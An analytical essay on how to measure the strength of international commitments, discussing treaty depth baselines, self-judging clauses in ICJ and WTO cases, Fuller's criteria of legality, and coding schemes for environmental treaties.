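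Multiplying tightness by ambition has the advantage over adding them that a commitment scores zero if it lacks either one. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3. A commitment with maximum tightness and no ambition scores 3 × 0 = 0, as does one with maximum ambition and no tightness, while a sum would give each of them 3 points. However, this works only if zero means "none". If a scorer numbers the same four steps from 1 to 4, both commitments score 4 and nothing can score zero.

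Some evidence suggests that ambitious goals achieve little when they aren't legally binding. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for goals that were specific, ambitious and not legally binding, such as the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They found such goals in 80 treaties, grouped the treaties into eight clusters, and asked whether the goals had led states to make costly policy changes they would not otherwise have made. The goals could have had this effect in only two clusters, on acid rain in Europe and on the ozone layer, and even there they mostly encouraged governments that were already willing. The study left out goals that had an identical legal duty, so it can't show whether making the remaining goals binding would have helped.

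Hofmann (2019), in *Policy Responses to New Ocean Threats*, applied the stringency index to rules for Arctic shipping and offshore oil and gas from 1950 to 2017, and found that stringency varied considerably between the bodies that made the rules. The index is practical because anyone can look up the earlier rules it uses for comparison. But a rule can be much stricter than the one before it and still only catch up with common practice. In a later case study, Hofmann (2021) found that more and more shipping companies had voluntarily changed to cleaner fuels, which made it easier for regulators to develop a ban on heavy fuel oil in the Arctic. The ban was a big change from the earlier rules, but less of a change from what those companies were already doing.

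### The baseline that nobody observes

Depth is measured against a baseline of what would have happened without the commitment, which nobody can observe once the commitment exists. Downs and colleagues suggested using either the situation when the parties signed or a projection of the earlier trend as a substitute, but they called both crude.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Countries A and B each emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, but A's emissions had been falling by 2 million tonnes a year, while B's had been rising by 2 million. Each country signs the sentence "The party shall emit no more than 80 million tonnes in 2035." The two promises get identical scores for obligation, precision and delegation. Depth is the baseline minus the target, or zero if the baseline is below the target.

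| Baseline for 2035 | A without the target | Depth for A | B without the target | Depth for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at signing | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Earlier trend | 80 | 0 | 120 | 40 |
| What would really have happened | 95 | 15 | 90 | 10 |

In the last row, A had been closing old coal plants and had almost none left, while B had already planned new nuclear power stations. The two promises are equally deep when measured against the level at signing, but B's is far deeper when measured against the trend. A's is actually slightly deeper, though no scorer could know that.

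Compliance figures would not show which commitment requires more change. Suppose A emits 80 million tonnes in 2035 and B emits 85 million, so A keeps its promise and B breaks its own. Measured against the trend, B cut 35 million tonnes and A cut nothing, but measured against the last row, A cut 15 million and B cut 5 million.

Downs and colleagues faced this problem with the START agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which cut strategic warheads by about 40%. The cut is deep whether it is measured against the arsenals of the time or against the trend. But both baselines reflect the behavior of a Soviet state that soon ceased to exist, and its successor might have cut its forces without any treaty.

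*Measuring environmental regulatory stringency* argues that the main obstacles to measuring stringency are conceptual, though people often treat it as a data-collection problem. One such obstacle is that the baseline can change after the promise is made. If the company in the Northfield example had already planned the tests, its promise has no depth on the day it is published. But if a rival is about to release a better model two years later and the company would like to skip the tests, the same promise now requires something of it. A scorer who measures depth only when the promise is made will underrate promises meant for bad times.

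### Scoring form and content apart

Abbott and colleagues can reply that this is a reason to keep depth out of the definition of legalization, just as they kept compliance out. If a score already combines form and depth, researchers cannot use it to test whether binding treaties are shallower. Hofmann's index avoids this problem as long as users can see tightness and ambition separately. One study of river treaties, however, counts depth as part of precision.

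The reply is convincing as a rule for research, but a high legalization score still doesn't indicate whether a promise will change anything.

The best available evidence on a trade-off concerns escape clauses. *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) used the same 587 trade agreements and found that deeper ones are more flexible. The deepest agreements are 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to have all four of the escape clauses studied, and they phase in tariff cuts over about eight more years. Escape clauses weaken obligation on the scale of Abbott and colleagues, so governments seem to accept deeper commitments along with easier exits. But agreements with more escape clauses also put more conditions on their use, which reduces some of the flexibility. Long agreements are also likely to contain more provisions of every kind, which could raise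 both the depth and flexibility scores. Baccini and colleagues did not test whether depth leads to flexibility or the other way round.

A correlation between form and depth across many treaties would not settle the question either. Governments that badly want to solve a problem may accept both a binding text and large cuts, while indifferent governments may accept neither. Form and depth would then rise together across treaties even if negotiators gave up some of one to get more of the other in every negotiation.

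Better evidence would come from negotiations in which the legal form changed for an outside reason, such as a legislature making clear that it would not ratify a treaty. Researchers would need successive drafts and a forecast of each party's behavior made before the talks began, so that early action in expectation of the treaty did not distort the baseline. If the parties accepted larger cuts relative to that forecast once they knew the text would not be binding, they were giving up binding form in exchange for depth.

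## Third view: strength depends on who interprets the commitment

Suppose a lease obliges a tenant to pay 900 euros on the first of each month "unless the tenant considers the flat unsatisfactory". The contract is binding, it states an exact sum and date, and the tenant would not pay without it. But the tenant can avoid paying by judging the flat unsatisfactory. On the third view, this is hardly a duty at all, because the person who owes the rent also decides whether it is due. The exception is a self-judging clause, like the words "where appropriate" in a company's promise to bring in outside testers.

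### Interpreting a duty and deciding it

States usually interpret their own obligations, with no higher authority to correct them, a practice the legal scholar Leo Gross called auto-interpretation. Opinio Juris' *Art and Auto-Interpretation of Treaties* (2009) summarises Gross as warning against separating a treaty too quickly from whoever interprets it. A government and a tribunal can read the same clause differently, and both readings may be reasonable. A scorer who looks only at the words therefore misses part of the commitment.

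In *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*, Gross distinguished interpreting a rule from deciding what it means. A state with no court above it may form its own view of its duties, but that view does not bind the other party, which can disagree, protest and retaliate. A decision would settle the matter for both. Under an ordinary treaty without a court, each state can only interpret. A self-judging clause comes closer to letting the bound party decide, because the other side has agreed in advance to accept its judgment.

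### Lauterpacht's argument in the Norwegian Loans case

The best-known attack on self-judging clauses came from a judge of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. States can file a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction over future disputes with any other state that has done the same, and they may attach reservations. France's declaration excluded matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction", "as understood by the Government of the French Republic".

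France later sued Norway on behalf of French investors who wanted Norwegian bonds repaid in gold. Norway had no such reservation, but declarations work reciprocally, so it could use France's. Norway stated that the matter was domestic, and in 1957 the Court declined the case without asking whether the statement was correct. It also declined to examine whether the reservation was valid, in a passage that *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Guerrero* quotes.

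Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, agreed that the Court could not hear the case, but on the ground that France's whole declaration was void. He argued that the Court's Statute lets the Court settle any dispute about its own jurisdiction, while the French reservation would let the French government settle it. Some lawyers replied that the Court still makes a decision when it accepts the government's view and declines the case. Lauterpacht called this a merely verbal point, because the Court would only be registering the government's decision.

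His second argument applies well beyond courts. France had accepted an obligation only to the extent that France itself believed it had accepted one, and this "means that it has undertaken no obligation". He found the same principle in domestic contract law. The French civil code, for instance, voids an obligation subject to a potestative condition, which is one that depends purely on the will of the person who owes the obligation.

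This argument seems to imply that treaties without a court aren't binding, but many are. Lauterpacht answered that those treaties fix what each party owes, and neither party can make a determination that the other must accept. Gross drew much the same distinction between interpreting and deciding.

Lauterpacht thought a government could plausibly describe almost any dispute as essentially domestic, because states mostly act on their own territory and under their own laws. Tariffs, immigration and the treatment of foreigners would all qualify. Even a territorial dispute might qualify, since Argentina had used a similar argument in 1955 when it refused to let the Court hear a dispute over Antarctic land. This reasoning weakens another objection France might have made, that its reservation covered only one class of disputes and left the rest of its obligation intact.

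The general duty to act in good faith was the most promising way to save the clause. Lauterpacht had taken this position in a 1953 report but now abandoned it. He wrote that a duty of good faith has legal meaning only if somebody impartial can find that a state has broken it, and the governments that used these reservations had deliberately denied the Court that power. The Court also could not tell a mistaken claim from a dishonest one without closely examining the merits of the case, and the reservation was meant to prevent that examination.

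Finally, he considered striking out the offending words and keeping the rest. Courts do this with contracts when the invalid part is not essential. These words were essential, because France would not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without them. India and South Africa had even cancelled earlier declarations so they could add similar words.

All of them followed an American model. When the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, the Senate excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America", a formula known as the Connally reservation after the senator who proposed it. Lauterpacht applied the same reasoning to it two years after the Norwegian case, in a suit Switzerland brought against the United States. He concluded in his dissent (ICJ 1959) that the Court had no valid American declaration before it. A majority of the Court has never adopted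 his view.

His argument is hard to answer for a clause that covers nearly everything, but weaker for a narrow one. If the tenant could withhold rent only for months when he considered the heating inadequate, he would still clearly owe it in July. Lauterpacht accepted that governments may limit their obligations to the barest minimum, so long as someone else decides whether that minimum applies. The strength of a promise with a self-judging clause therefore depends on how much the clause covers as well as who applies it.

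### One embargo, two wordings

A few words in a treaty can change how much a court will review. In May 1985 the United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua. A 1956 treaty between the two countries guaranteed freedom of commerce but allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The ICJ (1986) held that the party was not the sole judge of necessity, because the treaty did not refer to what the party "considers necessary".

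The American president had found in May 1985 that Nicaragua's policies were a threat, but those policies had not changed in four years, and the Court had no evidence of how they had become a threat by then. It ruled that the embargo was not necessary, and that the mining of Nicaraguan ports and the attacks on oil installations could not possibly have been necessary.

Nicaragua had meanwhile complained about the same embargo under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO later took over. GATT's security exception, Article XXI, does contain the missing words, covering action that a state "considers necessary". According to the GATT (1986) panel's report, the United States argued that this wording left the judgment to each state, so a panel could not address whether its claim to the exception was valid. SUNS (1986), a news service on trade and development,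 reported that the panel found that the issue was outside its mandate.

This is close to a controlled comparison, since the embargo was the same and the wording differed. But the panel also had restricted terms of reference, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

### What good faith can check

By 2008 the ICJ had a case in which the treaty did contain the word "considers". Djibouti had asked France for the file of a French investigation into the death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge, and France had refused. The treaty, a 1986 convention, obliged the two countries to help each other in criminal matters, but let either refuse a request if it "considers" that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

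In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the ICJ held that the clause gave France "a very considerable discretion", but that France still had to use it in good faith. The Court therefore checked whether the proper authority had made the decision and whether its reasons were of a kind that the convention allowed. The French investigating judge had written that the file contained documents from the intelligence services. The Court accepted this as sufficient, although it could not see from her note why she had not sent part of the file with those documents removed.

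The Court found that France had broken the convention's separate duty to give reasons for any refusal, because its ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply". The Court added that merely citing the relevant article would not have been enough, because a short explanation helps a state show its good faith and lets the other side change its request. But it held that France could still rely on the exception.

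Keith (2008), in *Declaration of Judge Keith*, agreed with the outcome but thought the Court had examined the reasons too lightly. On his test, a state must use such a power for the purpose for which the treaty gave it, and must ignore irrelevant matters. The French judge had complained that Djibouti's request did not state its purpose properly, a point unrelated to French security. She had not assessed what harm the particular documents might do or considered sending part of the file. The 35-volume file contained 25 sensitive documents, about 50 pages in all, and the defence minister had not opposed a partial handover. Keith concluded that France had failed the test, but stressed that he had reviewed only how France reached its decision, not its view of its own security.

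These judgments contradict Lauterpacht less directly than they seem to. He was dealing with a clause that took away the Court's power to judge, so nobody could assess good faith. The clause in the Djibouti case widened France's discretion under a treaty that the Court had the power to apply. The Court therefore met his condition for a meaningful duty of good faith, which was an impartial body that could find a breach.

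### Dividing up the GATT security exception

The question the 1986 panel avoided arose again when Ukraine complained about Russian limits on its trade. From 2014 Russia restricted the movement of Ukrainian goods across its territory, and from 2016 it made those bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan travel through Belarus and banned some of them. Russia relied on the part of Article XXI that lets a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if it does so "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". It argued that no panel could review a state's conduct once the state invoked this exception. The United States, a third party in the case, called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal criteria existed for judging what a state considers necessary for its security.

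The panel in the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed with both of them. It found that "which it considers" could grammatically let a state decide only whether an action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or also whether there is a war or emergency. The panel rejected the last reading. It reasoned that the exception limits a state's discretion by listing the situations in which the state may use it, and that the list would limit nothing if the state also decided whether it was in one of them. Wars and emergencies are also facts that an outsider can establish. And a treaty meant to make trade predictable could not let each member's duties depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of that member, which was the potestative condition Lauterpacht had objected to.

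The drafting history supported the panel. In 1947 an American delegate explained that an exception for anything a country called a security interest "would permit anything under the sun", and that the drafters were looking for a balance. The War Department's representative in the American delegation had proposed giving each member independent power to interpret the exception, but the delegation rejected this.

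After rejecting the widest reading, the panel still had to decide how closely to examine each of the remaining parts.

| Part of the exception | How the panel examined it | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency existed | Objectively, on the evidence | Yes, since 2014 |
| The action came during the emergency | Objectively, by the dates | Yes |
| Essential security interests were at stake | The state defines them in good faith and must describe them well enough to show that they are real | "Minimally satisfactory" |
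| The action was connected to those interests | The connection must not be implausible | Plausible |
| The action was necessary | The state decides | Not examined |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict or something close to it, such as a heightened crisis or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels did not count. The further a situation was from war, the more fully the panel expected a state to describe the interests at stake. Russia had said little about its interests, but they were fairly obvious because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict.

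Russia won, and the WTO adopted the report that April. A case note, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, describes the report as the first WTO ruling to discuss the exception.

The plausibility test is easy to pass. Ukraine argued that the 2016 measures were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that they were an immediate response to the agreement, but called this only part of the background because Ukraine's turn towards the EU was tied to the conflict. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, argue that Russia's economic motives cast doubt on the plausibility and good faith of its measures. The mixture of motives could well have mattered under a stricter test.

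The objective part of the exception proved much harder to satisfy. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled on cases that China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each brought against the steel and aluminium tariffs the United States imposed in 2018 on grounds of national security. The panels again reviewed for themselves whether there was an emergency in international relations, and found that the situation the United States described, centred on global overcapacity in steel, was not grave enough to be one. The American government rejected the rulings and repeated that the WTO had no authority to review a member's judgment about its own security.

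In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had been blocking appointments for years. The WTO does not adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the rulings have no binding force as long as the seats stay empty. Each side can keep its own reading of Article XXI, which is the situation Gross described.

### A ladder of reviewability

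These cases suggest a scale with four levels, depending on what an outsider may ask about the bound party's decision. In an invented treaty, an upstream country promises to release a fixed amount of river water to its neighbour every year, except in a drought. It then cuts the flow in a year when, on the evidence, no cut was necessary. It might have relied on a cautious but respectable forecast, sincerely believed a forecast that every expert had dismissed, or wanted to punish its neighbour over something else.

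| Review | Exception applies when | Cautious forecast | Discredited forecast | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | a cut is necessary | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Reasonableness | the country reasonably considers a cut necessary | Excused | Breach | Breach |
| Good faith only | the country considers a cut necessary | Excused | Excused | Breach |
| None | the country considers a cut necessary, and no tribunal may review its decision | Excused | Excused | Excused |

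Each step down the ladder excuses one more kind of conduct. The ICJ's treatment of the American embargo belongs at the top and the French reservation at the bottom. Ukraine argued before the WTO panel that a state must show it could reasonably have thought its measures necessary, which is close to a reasonableness standard. The panel applied a weaker plausibility test that requires slightly more than sincerity. Keith's test also falls between reasonableness and good faith, because it covers a government's purposes but not its assessment of the danger. The ICJ applied a light form of good faith review in the Djibouti case.

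The obligation scale of Abbott and colleagues does not make these distinctions. Their delegation scales record what kind of body hears a dispute, but not how much of the dispute it may examine. A treaty with a powerful court could therefore score high on delegation even if its most important exception left the court nothing to review.

A scorer using the ladder should apply it to each part of an exception separately, then consider how the parts fit together. If a state must meet several conditions to use an exception, the condition with the strictest review constrains it most. The United States could decide for itself that its steel tariffs were necessary, but this did not help once the panels found no emergency. If a treaty instead offers several separate exceptions, a state can pick the one with the loosest review and avoid the stricter review of the others.

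Good-faith review also depends heavily on evidence of motive. A government that cuts off the water to punish its neighbour is unlikely to admit it, and if it does not have to explain its decision, a court may have nothing to examine. A separate duty to give reasons, like the one France broke, can therefore strengthen a self-judging clause while leaving the decision to the state.

### The case for letting states judge for themselves

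Defenders of self-judging clauses argue that they are better than no commitment at all. A legislature that won't let foreign judges rule on national security may still agree to a treaty that leaves security to its own government, and the treaty will govern everything else. The 2019 panel accepted part of this argument when it described the exceptions in the trade agreements as flexibility that governments had thought necessary for the widest possible acceptance. Lauterpacht's own account of France, India and South Africa also supports the argument, since he considered the clause an essential condition of their consent.

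States may also be sparing in their use of such clauses. Before 2019, most uses of the GATT exception for war and emergencies had involved armed conflict or acute crisis, and the panel observed that members had generally shown restraint. A government that calls an ordinary trade dispute a security matter risks damaging its reputation and encourages others to do the same to it.

Lauterpacht had heard versions of these arguments. To those who stressed the moral value of a declaration with a self-judging clause, he replied that they were close to admitting it had no legal force. Others thought it ungracious to examine too closely what a state had given up voluntarily, but a state that gains prestige from its declaration and keeps its freedom of decision has not obviously given anything up. He also doubted that embarrassment would restrain governments, because they regularly use the reservations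 available to them and see nothing improper in it. Norway had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with no reservation except reciprocity, yet it used France's self-judging reservation when France sued.

The historical record only partly supports the defenders. Lauterpacht cited a United Nations survey of more than two hundred treaties on settling disputes from 1928 to 1948, of which perhaps six let a party decide for itself whether a dispute was covered. France replaced its reservation in 1959 with one that left the question to international law, so the clause was not indispensable for long. Such reservations have since almost disappeared from declarations to the ICJ, and a recent count found only four. The United States, however, kept the Connally reservation until it withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, during Nicaragua's case against it.

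Security may be different, since governments have kept the self-judging words in GATT for almost eighty years. The defence is most convincing for an exception like GATT's, which covers a limited subject and leaves a panel something to check, and least convincing for the French reservation, which could cover almost any dispute and left the Court nothing to review.

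## Fourth view: rules bind through shared practice

Much of international law has neither an agreed text nor a court that must hear disputes about it. Customary law forms when states follow a practice and believe that the law requires it, and it covers matters as serious as when a state may use force in self-defence. A method that scores documents cannot score this law, because it has no agreed text. On the fourth view, any rule, written or not, is binding because of how people make it, argue from it and act on it.

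### Finnemore and Toope's objections

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, criticised the special journal issue in which Abbott and colleagues had published their framework a year earlier. They accepted that obligation, precision and delegation describe some law, but objected to calling the three together "legalization", as if law consisted of nothing else. They thought "legal bureaucratization" might be more accurate. In their view, law constrains, but it also creates relationships and powers, such as the sovereignty that lets a government make treaties.

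Finnemore and Toope's most obvious complaint was that the special issue almost ignored custom. They argued, for example, that only customary norms made possible the human rights dialogue that Canada and Norway were holding with China, which had not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. The framework can cover custom. Abbott and colleagues put *jus cogens*, the rules that states cannot override even by agreement, at the strong end of obligation, and most of these rules are customary. But the contributors to the issue rarely applied the framework to custom.

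Finnemore and Toope also asked why these three features matter more than others. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that states should divide a continental shelf equitably, considering all the circumstances. That rule would score near the bottom for precision, yet it has shaped later negotiations and rulings. On delegation, they wrote that all human rights law outside Europe works without compulsory courts. This is too strong, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Honduras in 1988, and twenty-one states had accepted its jurisdiction by 1999. Their point holds better for environmental treaties, many of which rely on shared information and voluntary compliance.

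The three features can also work against each other. Finnemore and Toope took their example from an article on trade by Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin in the same special issue. When a draft agreement is precise, each industry can see exactly what it stands to lose, so the losers organise against it. Finnemore and Toope concluded that more precision tends to weaken the sense of obligation. However, Goldstein and Martin expected the opposite effect once an agreement is in force, because exporters who know they will be targets of retaliation have a reason to defend it.

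The most serious objection concerns obligation. Abbott and colleagues explained legal obligation by the legal norms, procedures and forms of argument that it brings into play. Finnemore and Toope called this circular, because it describes what follows from being bound but does not explain why anyone feels bound. They pointed instead to legitimacy. In their view, people are more likely to feel obliged by a rule if they helped to make it, if they understand why it is necessary, and if those who apply it give reasons that fit past practice. They suspected that legitimacy comes first, and that it also explains why states are willing to give courts authority.

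### The reply

Goldstein, Kahler, Keohane and Slaughter replied in *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001). They adapted a remark attributed to Mark Twain to say that criticizing others' concepts is much less trouble than developing new ones. They complained that Finnemore and Toope had not offered an alternative that was both broader and still coherent. They also considered their own argument to be "dynamic" and "process-oriented" already.

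The first point was fair in 2001. A researcher can look up whether a treaty requires ratification, but Finnemore and Toope had not shown how to assess a rule's legitimacy. The second point is only half right. Goldstein and colleagues had described law and politics as shaping each other, and they wanted to explain why an informal understanding or a custom sometimes becomes a written rule. That process is a change from one form to another, whereas Finnemore and Toope were asking how the people under a rule make and apply it.

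Neither point deals with the circularity, or with the choice of these three features over others. The best defence is probably the more modest one that Abbott and colleagues set out to describe the form of institutions, and a description can be useful without a theory of why people obey. Finnemore and Toope wrongly predicted that the concept would not lead to much further scholarship. But the framework does little to explain why rules bind.

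### Fuller's eight criteria

Finnemore and Toope took part of their account of legitimacy from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. *The Morality of Law* (Fuller 1964) tells the story of Rex, an inept king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Each failure points to something that law requires, and precision covers only some of these requirements.

| Criterion | In plain words | Does precision cover it? |
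|---|---|---|
| Generality | There are rules, so officials do not decide every case from scratch | Partly |
| Publicity | People can find out what the rules are | No |
| No retroactivity | The rules apply to future conduct | No |
| Clarity | People can understand what the rules require | Yes |
| Consistency | The rules do not require and forbid the same thing | Mostly, within one text |
| Possibility | People are able to do what the rules require | No |
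| Constancy | The rules do not change so often that nobody can plan by them | No |
| Congruence | Officials act as the rules say they will | No |

Generality is marked "partly" because a text that leaves everything to later judgement is imprecise, but an exact order about a single case is precise without being general. A secret treaty or a duty that nobody can perform can also be very precise.

The scores for obligation and delegation are only partial guides to constancy and congruence. A binding treaty is usually harder to change than a declaration, so obligation has some bearing on constancy. But a score describes a text on one day, so a rule that has stood for ten years scores the same as an identical one that replaced a different rule last month. That matters for AI safety policies, which companies revise often. Delegation has some bearing on congruence, because a court can correct officials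 who depart from the rules. But the delegation score reflects only the court's formal authority.

Constancy is a matter of degree, and counting revisions would measure it badly. The parties to the ozone treaties tightened their limits as the science developed, but a chemical company could still base its plans on them. A better measure is whether someone who relied on the old version would have had time to adjust to the new one.

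### How a rule becomes binding

Toope later helped to supply the alternative requested in the reply. In *Interactional international law*, Brunnée and Toope (2011) summarise a theory in which legal obligation has three sources. The first is a shared understanding that a matter needs rules, and roughly what they should be. The second is that the rules substantially meet Fuller's criteria. The third is a "practice of legality", in which the people who work with the rules keep making decisions and arguments that fit both the rules and the criteria. These people need not agree on goals. In the climate negotiations, governments, businesses and campaigners wanted very different things, but they used the same technical and legal language and understood what they were all engaged in.

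Brunnée and Toope concluded that the responsibility to protect was a social norm and not yet a legal one. This is the idea that other states may have to act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities, and a UN summit endorsed a version of it in 2005. Brunnée and Toope find that this version meets some of Fuller's criteria. Tying the responsibility to international crimes makes it clearer and more constant, and leaving decisions on intervention to the Security Council keeps it consistent with existing rules on the use of force. But the Council decides case by case and its permanent members have a veto, so nobody can predict when the norm will apply. Actual interventions did not match the norm either.

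The same reasoning can give a high rank to a norm that Abbott and colleagues would rank low. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all countries share the duty to protect the climate, but not equally. The principle's legal status is ambiguous, yet Brunnée and Toope find that it shaped how the climate regime developed. They hold that soft norms sometimes have more obligatory force than formal law, and that a treaty without enough practice to support it has no real effect.

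Critics such as H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz have accepted the eight criteria but doubted that they create obligation, arguing that they only make law effective. Clear and stable rules may do no more than let people predict each other's behavior. Scholars who explain law by self-interest can add that states keep such rules because they expect others to do so in return. Brunnée and Toope answer that people who can reason with a rule come to feel committed to it, a state that Fuller called fidelity. As evidence, they point to the ban on torture, which survived concerted attempts to weaken it by redefining torture after September 2001. The case does not settle much, because the ban is also one of the more precise and firmly binding norms in human rights law, and its legal form could explain its survival equally well.

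### Torture, disappearance and democracy in Latin America

A better test would compare norms with different degrees of legalization in the same region and period. Lutz and Sikkink (2000) made this comparison in *International Human Rights Law and Practice in Latin America*, their article for the special issue. They studied the ban on torture, the ban on forced disappearance (secret detention that the authorities refuse to acknowledge) and the right to democratic government.

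| Norm | Legalization | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| No torture | High: treaties with exact definitions, and courts in several countries | Credible evidence in 15 countries in 1975; widespread or frequent in 4 in 1999 |
| No disappearances | Medium: a UN declaration in 1992 and a regional treaty in 1994 | From 10 countries to almost none outside Colombia and Mexico by 1998 |
| Democratic government | Low: a regional resolution in 1991 and a protocol in force from 1997 | Every country except Cuba kept or regained elected government between 1978 and 1991 |

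Practice improved in all three areas, but least on torture, where legalization was highest. The torture figures may even overstate the improvement, because the earlier count includes any credible evidence of torture and the later one includes only widespread or frequent use. The timing is also evidence against legal form as the cause. Most of the return to elections came before the 1991 resolution, and disappearances in Honduras had largely stopped by the time the Inter-American Court ruled against the country.

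Lutz and Sikkink also compared countries in pairs. Uruguay and Paraguay both tortured prisoners extensively in the 1970s. Uruguay had joined a treaty that let victims complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, which in its early years decided more cases against Uruguay than against any other country. Paraguay had not joined. Enforcement of international law was not what brought about change in either country, although domestic opponents made good use of that law. When Guatemala's president seized power in 1993, other American states organised sanctions under the 1991 resolution, the constitutional court and journalists resisted, and he soon fell. A similar takeover in Uruguay in 1973 had led to more than a decade of dictatorship. The Guatemalan case shows a weakly legalized norm working quickly, but a little legalization may also have helped, since no such resolution existed in 1973.

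Lutz and Sikkink attribute the general improvement to a "norms cascade", a broad shift in what governments in the region considered acceptable. They acknowledge that the idea is hard to test. They write in their notes that earlier writers had not shown a cascade operating in practice, and that one suggested sign of its tipping point is a treaty's entry into force. Researchers who used that sign could hardly separate the cascade from legalization.

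Finnemore and Toope read the study as showing that precision and delegation played "absolutely no role" in compliance with these norms. That goes further than Lutz and Sikkink, who wrote that legal and political enforcement mechanisms reinforced all three norms. According to another abstract of their work, human rights norms in the region became more numerous, more precise and more strongly delegated between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, while practice improved. Yet behavior changed least on the most legalized norm.

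The three norms also differ in how hard they are to keep. Elections are held in public, but torture happens in police cells, and a government that wants to stop it must control thousands of officers. Later figures suggest that the problem is not limited to Latin America. According to *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, in an average year since 1987 some 83% of the states that had ratified the UN torture convention violated it at least minimally, and 42% did so systematically. The study of Latin America is good evidence that a norm can succeed with little legalization, but much weaker evidence that legalization has no effect, because governments may have written the strictest law for the hardest problem.

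### What a scorer would have to measure

In an invented example, two fishing ports adopt the sentence "No boat shall fish in the bay in May", and in each port ten boats break the rule in the first year. In one port, the skippers say that their engines failed and they drifted in, and the fish market refuses their catch. In the other, the skippers unload in daylight and the harbour master buys some of the fish for dinner. The two texts score the same on obligation, precision and delegation, and the ports score the same on compliance, but people still treat the sentence as a rule only in the first port.

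A scorer who accepted the fourth view would want to record that difference. The scorer can judge clarity and consistency from the text, and constancy from an archive of old versions. Judging congruence means comparing the rule with what officials decided. To find out whether an understanding is shared, the scorer must look at how people justify themselves when they break the rule, how others respond, and who had a say in drafting it. Brunnée and Toope's *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* applies Fuller's criteria to the climate convention in this way, discussing clarity, constancy and congruence separately.

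This is much more work than reading a document, and the evidence is less reliable. An excuse may show respect for a rule or merely a wish to avoid a fine. International lawyers have long had this problem with customary law, which requires proof that states believe they are bound. They usually infer the belief from consistent practice, but then the belief is no longer separate evidence. A new commitment is even harder to assess because it has no practice to examine. Someone judging it before the first crisis can only partly check Fuller's criteria.

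Congruence also brings some compliance back into the score, although Abbott and colleagues had excluded it so that researchers could test whether stronger rules are obeyed more. Within a country, a scorer can limit this problem by counting only what officials do and studying citizens' compliance separately. This does not work between states, because the same governments make, apply and are supposed to obey the rules. A researcher could instead score practice in one period and compliance in the next. That would at least show whether people later keep the rules they take seriously now, though a government with no reason to cheat in either period would look committed in both.

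## Can the three dimensions be measured? How treaties have been coded

Researchers who test whether more legalized agreements work better have mostly coded treaty texts, because few treaties have a record of practice that an outsider could score. Their coding rules must be simple enough to apply to dozens or hundreds of agreements, but the rules they have chosen are very different. Two teams can score the same treaty on the same three dimensions and disagree about whether it is hard law, because they count different features as part of the same dimension.

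### Three yes/no codes

Vally Koubi and colleagues compiled data on 178 environmental treaties that were open to all countries for ratification between 1950 and 2011. A later analysis of 111 of them used three yes/no codes:

- Precision is 1 if the treaty sets quantitative targets or has clear provisions.
- Obligation is 1 if the treaty sets up monitoring and enforcement.
- Delegation is 1 if the treaty provides a third-party body to settle disputes.

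A treaty counted as hard law only if all three codes were 1, which amounts to multiplying them. Under this rule, 313 of the 1,813 observations (17.26%) were hard law. This is not the share of treaties that are hard law, because each observation pairs a treaty with one country that negotiated it, so a treaty with fifty negotiating countries counts fifty times.

Binding treaties often lack both monitoring and enforcement, so it is odd that the obligation code treats a treaty without them as non-binding. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), who used similar codes in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, gave the Energy Charter Treaty 0 for monitoring and 0 for enforcement, although it is binding and lets foreign investors take governments to arbitration. The code's rationale is that non-binding texts don't need monitoring or enforcement, but they can have monitoring too. For example,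 a UN body followed up on Agenda 21, which was not legally binding on any state.

So the code measures supervision rather than obligation in the sense of Abbott and colleagues. On their scales, supervision mostly raises delegation. The choice is understandable, because states ratify a treaty in order to be bound by it. In a dataset of treaties open for ratification, a code for legal status would be 1 nearly everywhere, too uniform to be useful in a regression. A better substitute for legal status would be features from the middle of the obligation scale, such as reservations and escape clauses.

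The label "hard law" can make a finding about dispute settlement look like one about hard law in general. The analysis of 111 treaties tested whether left-wing democratic governments negotiate harder law than other democracies do. On the combined code they did, but only slightly, with the estimated probability of hard law rising from 4.4% to 7.6%. When the three codes were analysed separately, left-wing governments made no clear difference to precision or obligation. The whole effect came from delegation, where the probability of a dispute settlement body rose from about 71% to just over 80%.

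### Any three, or all of them

Böhmelt and Butkutė split the obligation code into one for monitoring and one for enforcement, and counted a treaty as hard law if at least three of the resulting four codes were 1. Under that rule, 104 of their 213 environmental treaties (48.83%) were hard law. The table lists some of their codes and shows the effect of a stricter rule.

| Treaty | Enforcement | Monitoring | Precision | Delegation | Hard if any three | Hard if all four |
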